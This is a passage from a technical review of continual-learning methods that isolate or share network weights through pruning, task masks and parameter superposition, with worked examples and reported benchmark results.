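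In the VGG-16 experiment with ImageNet pruned by 50%, the error on cars was 16.00% when cars were the first task added, 18.34% when they were second and 19.91% when they were third. Across the three datasets, a task's error was on average 3 percentage points higher when it was added third rather than first. Mallya and Lazebnik attribute this to fewer weights being available for each later task, and recommend adding the hardest or least related task first.

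Mallya and colleagues found a larger effect with five added tasks: birds, cars, flowers, paintings by artist and hand-drawn sketches. They added the tasks in this order and then in reverse. On VGG-16, the error on birds was 22.30% when they were added first and 29.69% when they were added last. For sketches, it was 24.88% when added first and 28.62% when added last. Flowers came third both times, and their error barely changed (10.33% and 10.25%).

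But the number of weights a task keeps cannot be the whole explanation. When Cars was added third, it kept 9.4 million weights and had an error of 19.91%. When it was added first and pruned by 90%, it kept only 6.7 million weights but had a lower error of 17.84%. One difference is that the first task could train 67 million weights before pruning, while the third could train only 37.7 million. Another is that a later task must run with every earlier task's weights switched on, whether they help or not.

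The DenseNet-121 results suggest that these inherited weights can do harm. The error on birds was 19.26% when that task was added first and 30.36% when it was added last. Training only a new output layer on the original ImageNet network gave 26.55%, which is better than adding birds last with PackNet. Pruning had hardly affected this network's ImageNet accuracy, so the harm probably came from the frozen weights for sketches, paintings, flowers and cars, which the few remaining free weights could not offset. This is a form of negative transfer, and PackNet's masks cannot prevent it because they never switch off an earlier task's weights.

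*Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) gives similar advice about order, but bases it on the similarities between tasks rather than a shortage of free weights. It analyses simple linear models that learn tasks in sequence, and finds that when tasks are positively correlated on average, the least typical should come first and the most typical last.

Over a longer sequence of tasks, a network can lose accuracy even if it forgets nothing. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested PackNet on ten radar-signal tasks, with five epochs per task. Backward transfer was essentially zero, but the average F1 score was 58.9%, against 73.0% for joint training. Their scores for networks trained on one task each average about 78.5%. Learning without Forgetting reached 67.0% despite losing 11 points on old tasks after learning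 them, so here PackNet's restrictions reduced accuracy more than its perfect retention helped.

### Biases and normalisation

A neuron's bias applies whichever connections are on, so masking the weights does not protect it. If training on a later task changed the bias, the network's outputs would change on every earlier task that uses the neuron, even if the weights for those tasks stayed the same. The method must therefore freeze the biases or store a separate set for each task.

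Mallya and Lazebnik froze the biases after the first round of pruning and retraining. Giving each task separate biases made almost no difference on VGG-16. The error was 25.62% with separate biases and 25.72% with shared ones on birds, 18.17% and 18.08% on cars, and 10.11% and 10.09% on flowers.

Batch normalisation, which many deeper networks use, is more troublesome. It rescales a neuron's value z to

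γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z, and γ and β are trained numbers. During training, the network computes μ and σ from each batch and keeps running averages for later use. These averages change whenever new data passes through, with no gradient involved, so setting gradients to zero does not protect them.

Suppose an old task relies on μ = 2, with σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0. An input of z = 3 then gives an output of 1. If training on a new task moves the running average to μ = 5, the same input gives −2, although no weight has changed. PackNet therefore freezes all four values after the ImageNet stage.

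Mallya and Lazebnik report that separate normalisation values for each task gave better results than frozen ones, but they kept the frozen ones for simplicity and to save storage. Mallya and colleagues measured the difference in a related method that learns masks over a fixed network. Separate values reduced the error on paintings from 28.67% to 25.92% on ResNet-50 and from 29.56% to 25.90% on DenseNet-121, and took about 1 MB of extra storage. On sketches, the gain was less than 0.3 points. Mallya and colleagues suspect that paintings benefited more because they differ so much from ImageNet's photographs. If so, separate values would be most useful for unrelated tasks.

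### Pruning whole filters

PackNet has to run the network once per task. Suppose a neuron receives two inputs of 1, one through a weight of 2 that belongs to task A and the other through a weight of −3 that belongs to task B. Its nonlinear function turns negative numbers into zero. Task A uses only the first weight, so the neuron outputs 2. Task B uses both weights, so the sum is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. One pass cannot serve both tasks because A's output of 2 can't be recovered from B's output of 0.

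Pruning whole filters or neurons solves this. In *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019) call the connections from freed neurons to a finished task's neurons "interference weights" and set them permanently to zero. Connections into freed neurons can then change in any way without affecting the finished task. A new task can still use the old neurons' outputs. Every old neuron computes the same value whichever task is running, so one pass can produce the answers for all tasks.

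Each neuron's bias and normalisation values then also belong to one task. *Eidetic Learning* (Dronen and Balestriero, 2025) therefore freezes these values along with the finished neurons, while new neurons learn their own.

Mallya and Lazebnik tried filter pruning on VGG-16, but could remove only 4,000 of its 12,416 filters, about 30%, before ImageNet accuracy fell substantially. Of these, 3,730 were in the fully connected layers near the output. That left just 270 in the convolutional layers, about 6% of the filters there, although a separate test had shown that new tasks benefit most from training those layers. As a result, the network had room for only one added task, and that task did badly:

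| Added task | New output layer only | Filter pruning | Weight pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 36.76 | 35.73 | 24.23 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 34.78 | 16.00 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 13.31 | 8.79 |

The original comparison lists an error of 13.97% for cars with weight pruning, but that is the separate network's error. The text gives 16.00%, the only one of the two figures that agrees with the reported average of 18.08% over the three positions.

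The limit of one task is specific to this network and pruning method. Golkar and colleagues fitted ten tasks into a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits after a different fixed shuffling of the pixels. Average accuracy was 98.42%, compared with 98.48% when the tasks were trained separately. The ten tasks occupied 18% of the first layer and 40% of the second, and about 25 tasks fitted before the second layer was full.

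These tasks are easy, however, and a narrow convolutional network filled up much sooner on small colour photographs. When Golkar and colleagues allowed pruning to reduce each task's validation accuracy by no more than 1%, the network ran out of room after four tasks and accuracy on the next ones fell sharply. With a limit of 2%, it lasted until the sixth and final task. They use the term "graceful forgetting" for deliberately accepting a small loss on each early task to avoid a large one later.

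### What newer methods change

PackNet ranks weights by size, which is only a rough guide to their usefulness. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, instead rank whole filters by their Shapley values, which measure how much each filter contributes to performance. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here it is the average gain in performance from switching on a filter, taken over every possible order of switching on the filters.

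Suppose accuracy is 10% with neither of two filters, 60% with either one and 70% with both. Removing one filter from the pair lowers accuracy by only 10 points, so a test that removes one filter at a time would make both look unimportant. The Shapley value gives each filter 30 points, the average of the 50 points it contributes when added first and the 10 it contributes when added second.

There are far too many possible orders to try them all, so Vahedifar and colleagues sample random ones, skip cases where too few filters are on for the network to work, and spend most of their effort on filters near the cutoff. They then freeze the highest-ranked filters for each task.

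On ImageNet split into ten tasks, this method reached 57.8% accuracy, against 48.7% for Winning SubNetworks, an earlier method by Kang and colleagues that selects individual weights, and neither forgot anything. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the scores in the same order were 71.7% and 59.7% when each of ten tasks used 3% of the network, and 79.8% and 64.0% when each used half. The best result depends on heavy reuse, because ten tasks cannot each have half of the filters to themselves. Vahedifar and colleagues credit the Shapley-value ranking for the advantage, but the methods also differ in whether they select filters or weights, so the comparison does not isolate the ranking's effect. The method needed about 24% more computation than the next-best method that stores no old data.

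Another change is to make the amount kept depend on the task. Dronen and Balestriero prune neurons in small steps until accuracy on the training data falls by more than a set limit, then restore the last version within the limit. In a trial with three tasks on ResNet-18, a limit of 0.3% froze 95% of the network and gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, while a limit of 3% froze only 27% and gave 84.0%. Dronen and Balestriero consider the self-attention layers of transformers difficult or even impossible to protect this way, so the method may not extend to language models.

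In *ENCL*, Putra, Zhou and colleagues (2026) skip pruning. They give each of K tasks a random mask covering 1/K of the network, limit the overlap between masks to 1% or 5%, and freeze each task's weights after training. They tested this on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, for use in low-power devices. On three of four image benchmarks, final accuracy was slightly higher than with a method that stores and replays old examples, and slightly lower on the fourth. This fits the earlier evidence that random masks can work well, but dividing the network equally again requires an estimate of the number of tasks.

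A network that runs out of free weights can add more. *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (2026) proposes adding hidden layers whenever the loss on held-out data stops falling, then pruning the less useful neurons and freezing the stable layers. The network then loses the fixed size that made packing attractive.

Other methods freeze weights less strictly. *SPARS* replaces strict separation with a penalty on changes to important weights. *AdaHAT* (2026) builds on HAT, which learns a mask for each task and blocks changes to the parts earlier tasks use. On a sequence of 50 shuffled-digit tasks, HAT used up its capacity early. *AdaHAT* always keeps some capacity for new tasks because it permits small updates to protected weights, but those updates mean it cannot guarantee that old tasks stay exactly as they were. It did not outperform HAT during the first eight tasks, when HAT still had capacity.

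## Letting tasks share weights through separate masks

In PackNet, a later task runs on every weight that earlier tasks kept, including weights that make it perform worse. Choosing a separate mask for each task avoids this because the mask can switch off any weight, whichever task trained it. Two masks can also overlap without harming either task, as long as the weights, biases and normalisation values that both tasks use never change.

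### Why overlap can be harmless

The two-weight network from the first section shows how one weight can serve two tasks without changing. The network computes m₁w₁ + m₂w₂, and it should output 1 for task A and −1 for task B. Suppose the weights stay fixed at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. Task A's mask (1, 1) gives 2 − 1 = 1, and task B's mask (0, 1) gives −1. Both tasks use w₂ and have zero loss, and neither weight needs any training.

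These values were convenient. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.2, no mask would give 1 or −1. But a network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so ten weights allow 1,024, and a large network may have a good mask for almost any task. Each mask then holds what the network learns about its task.

Three methods use overlapping masks. Piggyback learns masks over a network already trained on ImageNet. Supermasks in Superposition (SupSup) learns them over random weights that are never trained. Winning SubNetworks (WSN) lets a task reuse weights from earlier tasks but trains only the weights that no earlier task uses.

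### How scores turn into a mask

Gradient descent works by small steps, but a mask entry can only jump between 0 and 1. In Piggyback, Mallya and colleagues therefore give each weight w a score s, which can take any value. The mask entry m is 1 if the score is at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise. If x is the input that reaches the weight and y is the neuron's output, the gradient for the mask entry is

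∂L/∂m = (∂L/∂y) · w · x

To get the gradient for the score, the chain rule would multiply this by the rate at which m changes with s. That rate is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the scores would never move. The straight-through estimator simply leaves the factor out and updates the score with the mask's gradient:

s ← s − η · ∂L/∂m

Suppose a neuron has three inputs of 1 and its output is too high, so the loss rises at a rate of 1 as the output rises. The scores start at 0.010 and the threshold is 0.005, as in Piggyback. The step size is 0.01.

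| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Score after one step | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Mask after one step | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron's output falls from 0.5 to −0.4, although no weight has changed. The gradient doesn't depend on whether the weight is on, so the score of a switched-off weight keeps updating and the weight can be switched back on later. This gradient is a rough estimate because it treats switching a weight off as a small change, but it works well in practice.

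All of Piggyback's scores start above the threshold, so training begins with the complete pretrained network. Masks that started with half their entries at zero did not perform well. After training, Mallya and colleagues discard the scores and keep only the mask, which adds about 3% to the network's storage for each task.

### Masks over a pretrained network

Mallya and colleagues added the same five tasks as in their PackNet comparison. The table gives the percentage of test images that Piggyback and separately fine-tuned networks each misclassified.

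| Task | VGG-16, Piggyback | VGG-16, separate | ResNet-50, Piggyback | ResNet-50, separate | DenseNet-121, Piggyback | DenseNet-121, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 20.99 | 21.30 | 18.41 | 17.17 | 19.50 | 18.08 |
| Cars | 11.87 | 12.49 | 10.38 | 8.17 | 10.87 | 8.64 |
| Flowers | 7.19 | 7.35 | 5.23 | 3.44 | 5.31 | 3.49 |
| Paintings | 29.91 | 29.84 | 28.67 | 24.40 | 29.56 | 23.59 |
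| Sketches | 22.70 | 23.54 | 20.09 | 19.22 | 20.30 | 19.48 |

On VGG-16, masks did as well as separate networks and used 621 MB of storage instead of 3,222 MB. On the more compact networks, error was 0.8 to 6 points higher with masks than with separate networks. The gap was largest on paintings, where giving each task its own normalisation values removed more than half of it. The order of the tasks does not affect the results, and ImageNet accuracy does not change.

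The masks overlap heavily. On VGG-16, the flower mask switched off only 4.5% of the weights and the bird mask 14.1%, so the two tasks must share at least 81% of the network. The painting mask switched off 34.1%. For birds and flowers, most of the changes were in the later layers, while paintings also needed some changes in the early ones.

The Visual Decathlon benchmark is a more varied test, with ten tasks that include recognising pedestrians, digits, aircraft and human actions. Piggyback averaged 76.60% accuracy, against 76.51% for ten separate fine-tuned networks in an earlier paper, and needed only 1.28 times the storage of one network. It did better than the separate networks on pedestrians (97.0% against 92.8%) but worse on actions (47.5% against 51.2%).

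Piggyback relies on the pretrained network's features. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the error on birds was 18.41%. It rose to 28.50% with a network trained on scenes from Places365 and to 66.24% with random weights. On cars, the three errors were 10.38%, 13.70% and 77.79%. Piggyback may therefore do badly on a task that has little in common with the original one. Mallya and colleagues also point out that the added tasks cannot benefit from one another, since each mask uses only what the network learned from its original task.

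### Masks over random weights

Although random weights had given poor results, *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) made the approach work on tasks with fewer classes. In its method, SupSup, every weight in a layer has the same size and a random sign, and the weights never change. A supermask is a mask that makes such an untrained network perform a task.

SupSup also learns its masks through scores and the straight-through estimator. In its large image experiments, it keeps a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring weights instead of applying a threshold, so the user sets each subnetwork's size. It can regenerate its random weights from a single number, the random seed, so it stores only the seed, the masks and each task's normalisation values.

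Wortsman and colleagues randomly split ImageNet into 100 ten-class tasks. They compared SupSup with BatchEnsemble using ResNet-50, with the task identity known. BatchEnsemble trains the weights on the first task and then learns only multipliers for the rows and columns of each weight matrix.

| Method | Average accuracy | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SupSup, largest masks | 89.58% | 195 MB |
| SupSup, medium masks | 88.68% | 101 MB |
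| SupSup, smallest masks | 86.37% | 66 MB |
| BatchEnsemble | 81.50% | 125 MB |
| Separate models | 92.55% | 10,223 MB |

The largest masks were 3 points less accurate than the separate models but needed less than a fiftieth of the storage. Wortsman and colleagues copied the figures for BatchEnsemble and the separate models from the BatchEnsemble paper. They also say that each separate model, except for its final layer, was trained on all earlier tasks as well as its own, so some of the 3-point gap may come from what these models learned from other tasks.

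The masks are small because SupSup stores only the positions of the active weights, at two bytes each. The largest masks take just under 2 MB per task, so each can include at most about a million of ResNet-50's 25 million weights, or 4%. Disjoint subnetworks of that size would use all the weights after 25 tasks.

SupSup's result is compatible with Piggyback's failure on random weights. Choosing among ten classes is much easier than choosing among 200 kinds of bird. Wortsman and colleagues also changed how the random weights were drawn and controlled the size of the masks. Their experiment does not show that random weights would be good enough for tasks with hundreds of classes.

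Earlier masks can also help with later tasks. Wortsman and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and started each task's scores from the average of all earlier masks. This raised SupSup's accuracy from 89.57% to 91.66%, about the same as separate models (91.62%). They estimate that applying a mask adds about 1% to ResNet-50's running time. All these results assume that the task is known, though SupSup can also infer it from how confident the network's outputs are.

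### What a random network contains

There is a mathematical reason to expect good masks over random weights. In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) consider any target network with l layers, bounded weights and a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero. They prove that a random network with 2l layers and enough neurons per layer very probably contains a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most a chosen error ε for every input of bounded size. The number of active weights in the subnetwork is at most a constant multiple of the number in the target.

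The extra layers allow random weights to imitate a trained one. Each path through an intermediate neuron multiplies the input by two random weights. With enough paths, the product on one of them will be close to the target weight, and the mask can keep that path and switch off the others. The construction uses two paths for each target weight, one for positive inputs and one for negative, because each intermediate neuron blocks one sign.

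The required width grows polynomially with the size of the target, with 1/ε and with log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) reports that later proofs require only a logarithmic factor more neurons per target weight, and that the result also holds for convolutional networks.

For a random network to contain good subnetworks for T targets at once, with a total failure probability of at most 1%, it is enough that each target has a failure probability δ of 0.01/T. The width depends on δ through log(1/δ), which here equals log(100T). Going from ten tasks to 1,000 only raises this logarithm from 6.9 to 11.5. In principle, then, the network barely has to grow as tasks are added, because their masks can overlap, but the storage for the masks still grows with every task.

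The theorem shows that good masks exist, but not that training will find them. Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every dataset. Ordinary training has the same limitation but often works in practice.

Masks that can only remove whole neurons are much weaker. Malach and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, choosing among random neurons is equivalent to training only the output layer. The result therefore depends on being able to switch individual connections on and off.

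### Reusing old weights and training new ones

WSN combines a choice of old weights with the training of new ones. Kang and colleagues start from random weights and learn the weights and their scores together. For each new task, the method repeats four steps on every batch:

1. In each layer, switch on the c% of weights with the highest scores.
2. Run the batch through this subnetwork and compute the loss.
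3. Update the weights that no earlier task uses.
4. Update the scores with the straight-through estimator.

When training ends, WSN stores the mask and freezes all the weights in it. The third step uses the rule

θ ← θ − η · (∂L/∂θ ⊙ (1 − M))

where M has a one for every weight in any earlier task's mask. The scores have no such restriction, which is why a new task can select frozen weights.

For example, suppose a layer has ten weights and each task may use four. The first task trains w₁ to w₄. The second selects w₃ to w₆ but trains only w₅ and w₆. The third selects w₂, w₄, w₆ and w₇ and trains only w₇. The three tasks use seven weights in total, while disjoint subnetworks of the same size would need twelve. The third task leaves w₁, w₃ and w₅ off, which PackNet would not allow.

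Kang and colleagues checked whether the reused weights matter by switching them off after training on 40 tasks from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Accuracy fell sharply, and the first convolutional layer was the most sensitive. From about the seventh task, the weights already in use seemed nearly sufficient for new tasks.

### Five unlike tasks and a hundred similar ones

Kang and colleagues also compared WSN with PackNet and SupSup. One benchmark is the set of five dissimilar image datasets from the first section, which also contains CIFAR-10 and letters in different typefaces. Another has 100 tasks, each to recognise 12 handwritten characters, and includes rotated copies of the images. These tasks have much more in common, since all the characters consist of similar lines and curves.

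To compare storage, they define capacity as a percentage of one dense network:

Capacity = share of weights that at least one task uses + (1 − α) · T/32

The second term is the storage for T masks, and α is the proportion that compression saves, about 0.78. The masks then add 3.4% to storage for five tasks and 69% for 100.

| Method | Five datasets, accuracy | Five datasets, capacity | 100 character tasks, accuracy | 100 character tasks, capacity |
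| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate networks | 93.44% | 500% | 82.13% | 10,000% |
| PackNet | 92.81% | 83% | 30.70% | 399% |
| SupSup | 93.28% | 104% | 58.14% | 407% |
| WSN, best setting | 93.41% | 86% | 87.28% | 80% |
| Joint training | 91.54% | 100% | 81.23% | 100% |

Kang and colleagues took two baseline accuracies from other papers, the 91.54% for joint training from the paper that introduced Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), a rival method, and the 82.13% for separate networks on the character tasks from a paper on another method, Additive Parameter Decomposition. They ran the other methods in the table themselves and averaged five runs.

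On the five datasets, all three masking methods came within 0.7 points of separate networks, and WSN's deficit of 0.03 points is smaller than the variation between runs. All three methods also beat joint training by 1.3 to 1.9 points. Although the joint training figure was copied, the margin suggests that dissimilar tasks lose more from joint training than from isolation. However, all five are ten-class image tasks, so they are more closely related than recognizing digits and predicting house prices.

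The character tasks gave very different results. PackNet's accuracy was 30.70%, not far above the 8.3% expected from guessing. In this experiment, it kept 2% of the remaining free weights for each task, so the hundredth task received only 0.27% of the network as new weights. PackNet more likely failed because it had so few new weights and couldn't leave out unhelpful old ones than because it lacked reuse, as Kang and colleagues suggest. Its original design does reuse earlier weights, as they point out elsewhere in the paper. A different pruning rate might also have helped.

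SupSup avoids both problems, but its random weights contain nothing learned from earlier characters. WSN can use such knowledge selectively, and it beat even separate networks by 5 points. But this was the best of six settings for the share of weights per task, and only two exceeded 82.13%. GPM reached 85.24% with one shared set of weights and no masks, by avoiding updates in directions that matter for earlier tasks. The advantage therefore seems to come from reusing learned weights, which is possible with or without masks.

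The capacity formula implies that WSN's 100 subnetworks together used about 11% of the weights, although each used 5%. Disjoint subnetworks of the same size would have filled five networks.

The capacity figures for the other methods are higher than they need to be. PackNet's 399% matches the sum of 87% for the weights and 312% for 100 uncompressed masks, whereas WSN's masks are compressed. PackNet could store one task number per weight, because each task uses all the weights trained for it and for earlier tasks. Seven bits per weight are enough for 100 tasks, which would bring its total to about 109%. SupSup's figure includes its random weights, even though a seed can regenerate them.

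Joint training does better on some other benchmarks. In the follow-up paper *Continual Learning*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) report results for ten tasks from CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen classes, 20 tasks from CIFAR-100 with related classes grouped together, and 40 tasks from TinyImageNet. Their joint-training figures again come from an earlier paper.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random classes | CIFAR-100, grouped classes | TinyImageNet |
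| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PackNet | 72.39% | 58.78% | 55.46% |
| SupSup | 75.47% | 61.70% | 59.60% |
| WSN, half the weights per task | 77.67% | 61.58% | 69.88% |
| Joint training | 79.75% | 61.00% | 77.10% |

WSN trailed joint training by 2 points on the random classes and by 7 on TinyImageNet. Adding a module that processes images by their frequency components raised WSN to 79.00% and 72.04%, still below joint training. One likely reason is that WSN's early tasks cannot benefit from later ones, whereas in joint training every task can benefit from all the others. Joint training had no such advantage on the grouped classes. Grouping makes each task more distinct from the rest, so training the tasks together may have helped less.

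## How many tasks fit in one network

Disjoint subnetworks can together use at most 100% of the weights, so ten tasks fit if each gets 10%, and 33 fit if each gets 3%. The shares need not be equal, and PackNet gives each later task fewer new weights than the one before. Overlapping masks avoid this limit, but the masks themselves must be stored. Another approach adds whole models together in the same weights, where each model acts as noise for the others.

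### Accuracy and the size of the share

In WSN, the user sets the percentage of weights that each task uses, so its results give a rough idea of how small a task's share can be. Kang and colleagues tried six settings. The table shows average accuracy on four of their benchmarks.

| Share per task | Five datasets (5 tasks) | CIFAR-100, random classes (10 tasks) | TinyImageNet (40 tasks) | Handwritten characters (100 tasks) |
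| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 90.57% | 72.23% | 68.72% | 80.68% |
| 5% | 91.61% | 73.56% | 71.22% | 87.28% |
| 10% | 92.67% | 75.46% | 71.96% | 83.10% |
| 30% | 93.22% | 77.12% | 70.92% | 81.89% |
| 50% | 93.41% | 77.46% | 69.06% | 79.80% |
| 70% | 92.38% | 78.08% | 67.18% | 79.02% |

On the five datasets, separate networks averaged 93.44% accuracy. Cutting each task's share of the weights from 50% to 10% lowered WSN's accuracy by only 0.74 points, and cutting it to 3% lowered it by 2.84. If disjoint subnetworks did as well, one network could hold two such tasks at 93.4%, ten at 92.7% or 33 at 90.6%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because WSN's later tasks also use weights trained for earlier ones.

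The tasks' subnetworks overlap considerably. When each of the five tasks used 3% of the weights, together they used about 8.7%, not counting the storage for masks. Disjoint subnetworks would have used 15%, and independent random masks about 14%. When each task used 50%, together they used 83%, compared with 97% for random masks.

A larger share can also reduce accuracy. If each task uses 70% of the network, the first task freezes that 70% and leaves 30% for all the others. The second task must then reuse frozen weights amounting to at least 40% of the network, whether they help or not. This may explain why the best share was only 10% for the 40 TinyImageNet tasks and 5% for the 100 character tasks, though the benchmarks differed in their networks as well as their number of tasks.

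### The cost of the masks

A mask takes one bit per weight, so N masks take N bits per weight if they can overlap freely. At 32 tasks, the masks take up as much space as the 32-bit weights.

PackNet's masks need much less storage because each task's mask contains all the earlier ones. For N tasks, it is enough to store one task number per weight, which takes log₂(N) bits, rounded up.

| Tasks | Nested masks, bits per weight | Free masks, bits per weight | Free masks compared with 32-bit weights |
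| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | one eighth |
| 32 | 5 | 32 | equal |
| 100 | 7 | 100 | 3 times |
| 2,500 | 12 | 2,500 | 78 times |

Mallya and Lazebnik calculate the extra storage needed for VGG-16, which takes up 537 MB without its output layer. One added task requires about 17 MB, and three require about 34 MB, a sixteenth of the network's size. In practice they used eight bits per weight, or about 134 MB, because their software had no smaller unit.

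Free masks can also be compressed if many of their entries are zero or if they resemble one another. Kang and colleagues combine the masks of several tasks into one whole number per weight, then use Huffman coding, which gives the most common numbers the shortest codes. With seven masks, this reduces mask storage by 78%, the figure used in their capacity formula. At that rate, each task's mask takes 0.22 bits per weight, and the masks would take up as much space as the weights at about 145 tasks. They assume the same reduction whatever share of the weights each task uses. The reduction is probably smaller when each task uses half the weights, because a mask with equal numbers of ones and zeros is the hardest to compress.

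### What counts as one model

It is debatable whether the network in SupSup holds the tasks at all, because its weights stay random and everything it learns about a task is in that task's mask and normalisation values. One could describe its 100 ImageNet masks as 100 small models that all need the same random numbers to run. Deleting one mask would leave the others intact.

Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as a single model, but they say the practical goal has become learning many tasks as efficiently as possible, which makes total storage the fairest measure. SupSup does well on this measure, since its largest set of 100 masks takes only about twice as much space as one ordinary ResNet-50. SupSup also learned 2,500 shuffled-digit tasks. At one bit per weight, the masks for those tasks take as much space as 78 networks with 32-bit weights, while 2,500 separate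 networks would take 32 times as much.

Wortsman and colleagues also tried to keep storage from growing with each task. They stored the masks in a Hopfield network, which holds many patterns of +1 and −1 in one matrix. To store a pattern z with d entries, it adds (1/d)zzᵀ to a d × d matrix, whose size never changes. The matrix would be enormous for masks with one entry per weight, so they masked neurons instead. In a test with five tasks, each distinguishing two digits, a gradient search recovered the right mask in under 30 steps. Five masks are too few to show how many would fit, and patterns in a Hopfield network interfere with one another more as their number grows.

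### Adding whole models together

Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, apply a similar idea to the weights themselves. In their method, parameter superposition, each model has its own context, which in the simplest version is a random list of +1s and −1s with one sign per input to a layer. The method has three steps:

1. Multiply each model's weights by its context.
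2. Add the results together and store only the sum.
3. To run a task, multiply the sum by that task's context again.

Multiplying by the same sign twice changes nothing, so the third step restores the chosen model exactly. The other models remain scrambled and act as noise.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A's weights | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A's context | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
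| Model B's weights | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| B's context | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Stored sum | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum times A's context | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The recovered weights are a poor copy of model A's, and the third has the wrong sign. But for the input (1, 1, −1, 1), they give an output of 4, close to model A's 5, because the errors partly cancel.

A context is much smaller than a mask. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, a context has 1,000 signs and a mask has a million bits. Cheung and colleagues also tried random rotations as contexts. These gave slightly better accuracy, but each rotation can take as much storage as a separate network.

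### How the noise grows

Let w(s) be model s's weights into one neuron, c(s) its context and x the input. Recovering model k from a sum of K models gives

output = Σⱼ wⱼ(k)xⱼ + Σₛ Σⱼ wⱼ(s)cⱼ(s)cⱼ(k)xⱼ

where s runs over every model except k. The first part is the correct output and the rest is noise. Each product cⱼ(s)cⱼ(k) is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The noise therefore averages zero, and its variance is

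Σₛ Σⱼ wⱼ(s)²xⱼ²

Suppose the neuron has N inputs, every weight has size a and every input has size b. The variance is then (K − 1)N·a²b², so the typical noise is ab√((K − 1)N). If the input is perfectly aligned with the neuron's weights, every product wⱼ(k)xⱼ is positive and the signal is abN. Dividing the noise by the signal gives

noise / signal = √((K − 1)/N)

With 1,000 inputs, the noise level is about 0.10 for 11 models and 0.32 for 101. Doubling the width lets the network hold about twice as many models at the same noise level.

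Cheung and colleagues derive the same rate, but their summary formula is misleading. It makes the noise, rather than the squared noise, proportional to (K − 1)/M times the square of the signal, where M is the input width. With the noise squared, taking the square root of both sides gives the ratio above.

The noise-to-signal ratio depends heavily on how well the input aligns with the neuron's weights. If η is the cosine of the angle between them, the signal shrinks to η·abN and the ratio grows to √((K − 1)/N)/η. With 11 models, 1,000 inputs and η = 0.1, the noise is as large as the signal. For an input unrelated to the weights, η is typically about 1/√N, so one additional model makes the noise about as large as the signal, however wide the layer. Cheung and colleagues state that η must be large for the interference to be relatively small.

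Cheung and colleagues tested the method on 50 digit tasks with shuffled pixels, learned in sequence. With 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first task barely changed after training on the other 49. Narrower networks forgot more, which is consistent with the formula. For 50 models, the ratio is 0.15 at a width of 2,048 and 0.62 at a width of 128. Averaged over the last ten tasks, accuracy was 97.6% with random signs and 61.8% for an ordinary network. This measure makes forgetting look smaller because the last tasks had the fewest later updates to disturb them. A ResNet-18 also lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10 after learning four sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100. They leave open how many models can fit in one network.

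### Superposing fine-tuned models

In *RanDeS*, Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) use random signs to store many fine-tuned versions of the same model. They keep the original model separately and superpose only the deltas, the changes that fine-tuning made to its weights, so the noise comes from the deltas alone. They also shuffle each delta's layers, which further reduces the similarity between deltas. A random seed can regenerate the signs and the shuffling.

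The table gives their results for versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, an image model. The plain sum adds the deltas without signs or shuffling, and the masking method, TALL-masks, stores a mask for each task.

| Tasks | Separate models | Plain sum | Masks | RanDeS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 94.4%, 10.53 GB | 84.0%, 1.59 GB | 94.2%, 5.42 GB | 94.3%, 2.87 GB |
| 14 | 93.5%, 18.18 GB | 79.1%, 1.59 GB | 92.4%, 7.34 GB | 93.0%, 2.87 GB |
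| 20 | 94.2%, 25.84 GB | 73.8%, 1.59 GB | 93.2%, 9.25 GB | 93.5%, 2.87 GB |

On eight text tasks with Flan-T5, RanDeS matched the separate models' average of 86.4% with a quarter of the storage. On image tasks, it scored 0.1 points below the separate models at 8 tasks and 0.7 points below at 20, where it used a ninth of the storage. Adding a model takes no more space but adds noise, so the number of tasks one network can hold is still limited.

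### Running several small networks at once

A context recovers one model at a time, whereas circuits in superposition is a mathematical construction that lets one large network run several small ones at the same time. The large network has D neurons per layer, and each of the T small networks, or circuits, has d neurons per layer. The circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, so they must share its neurons. This works only if few circuits are active on any one input.

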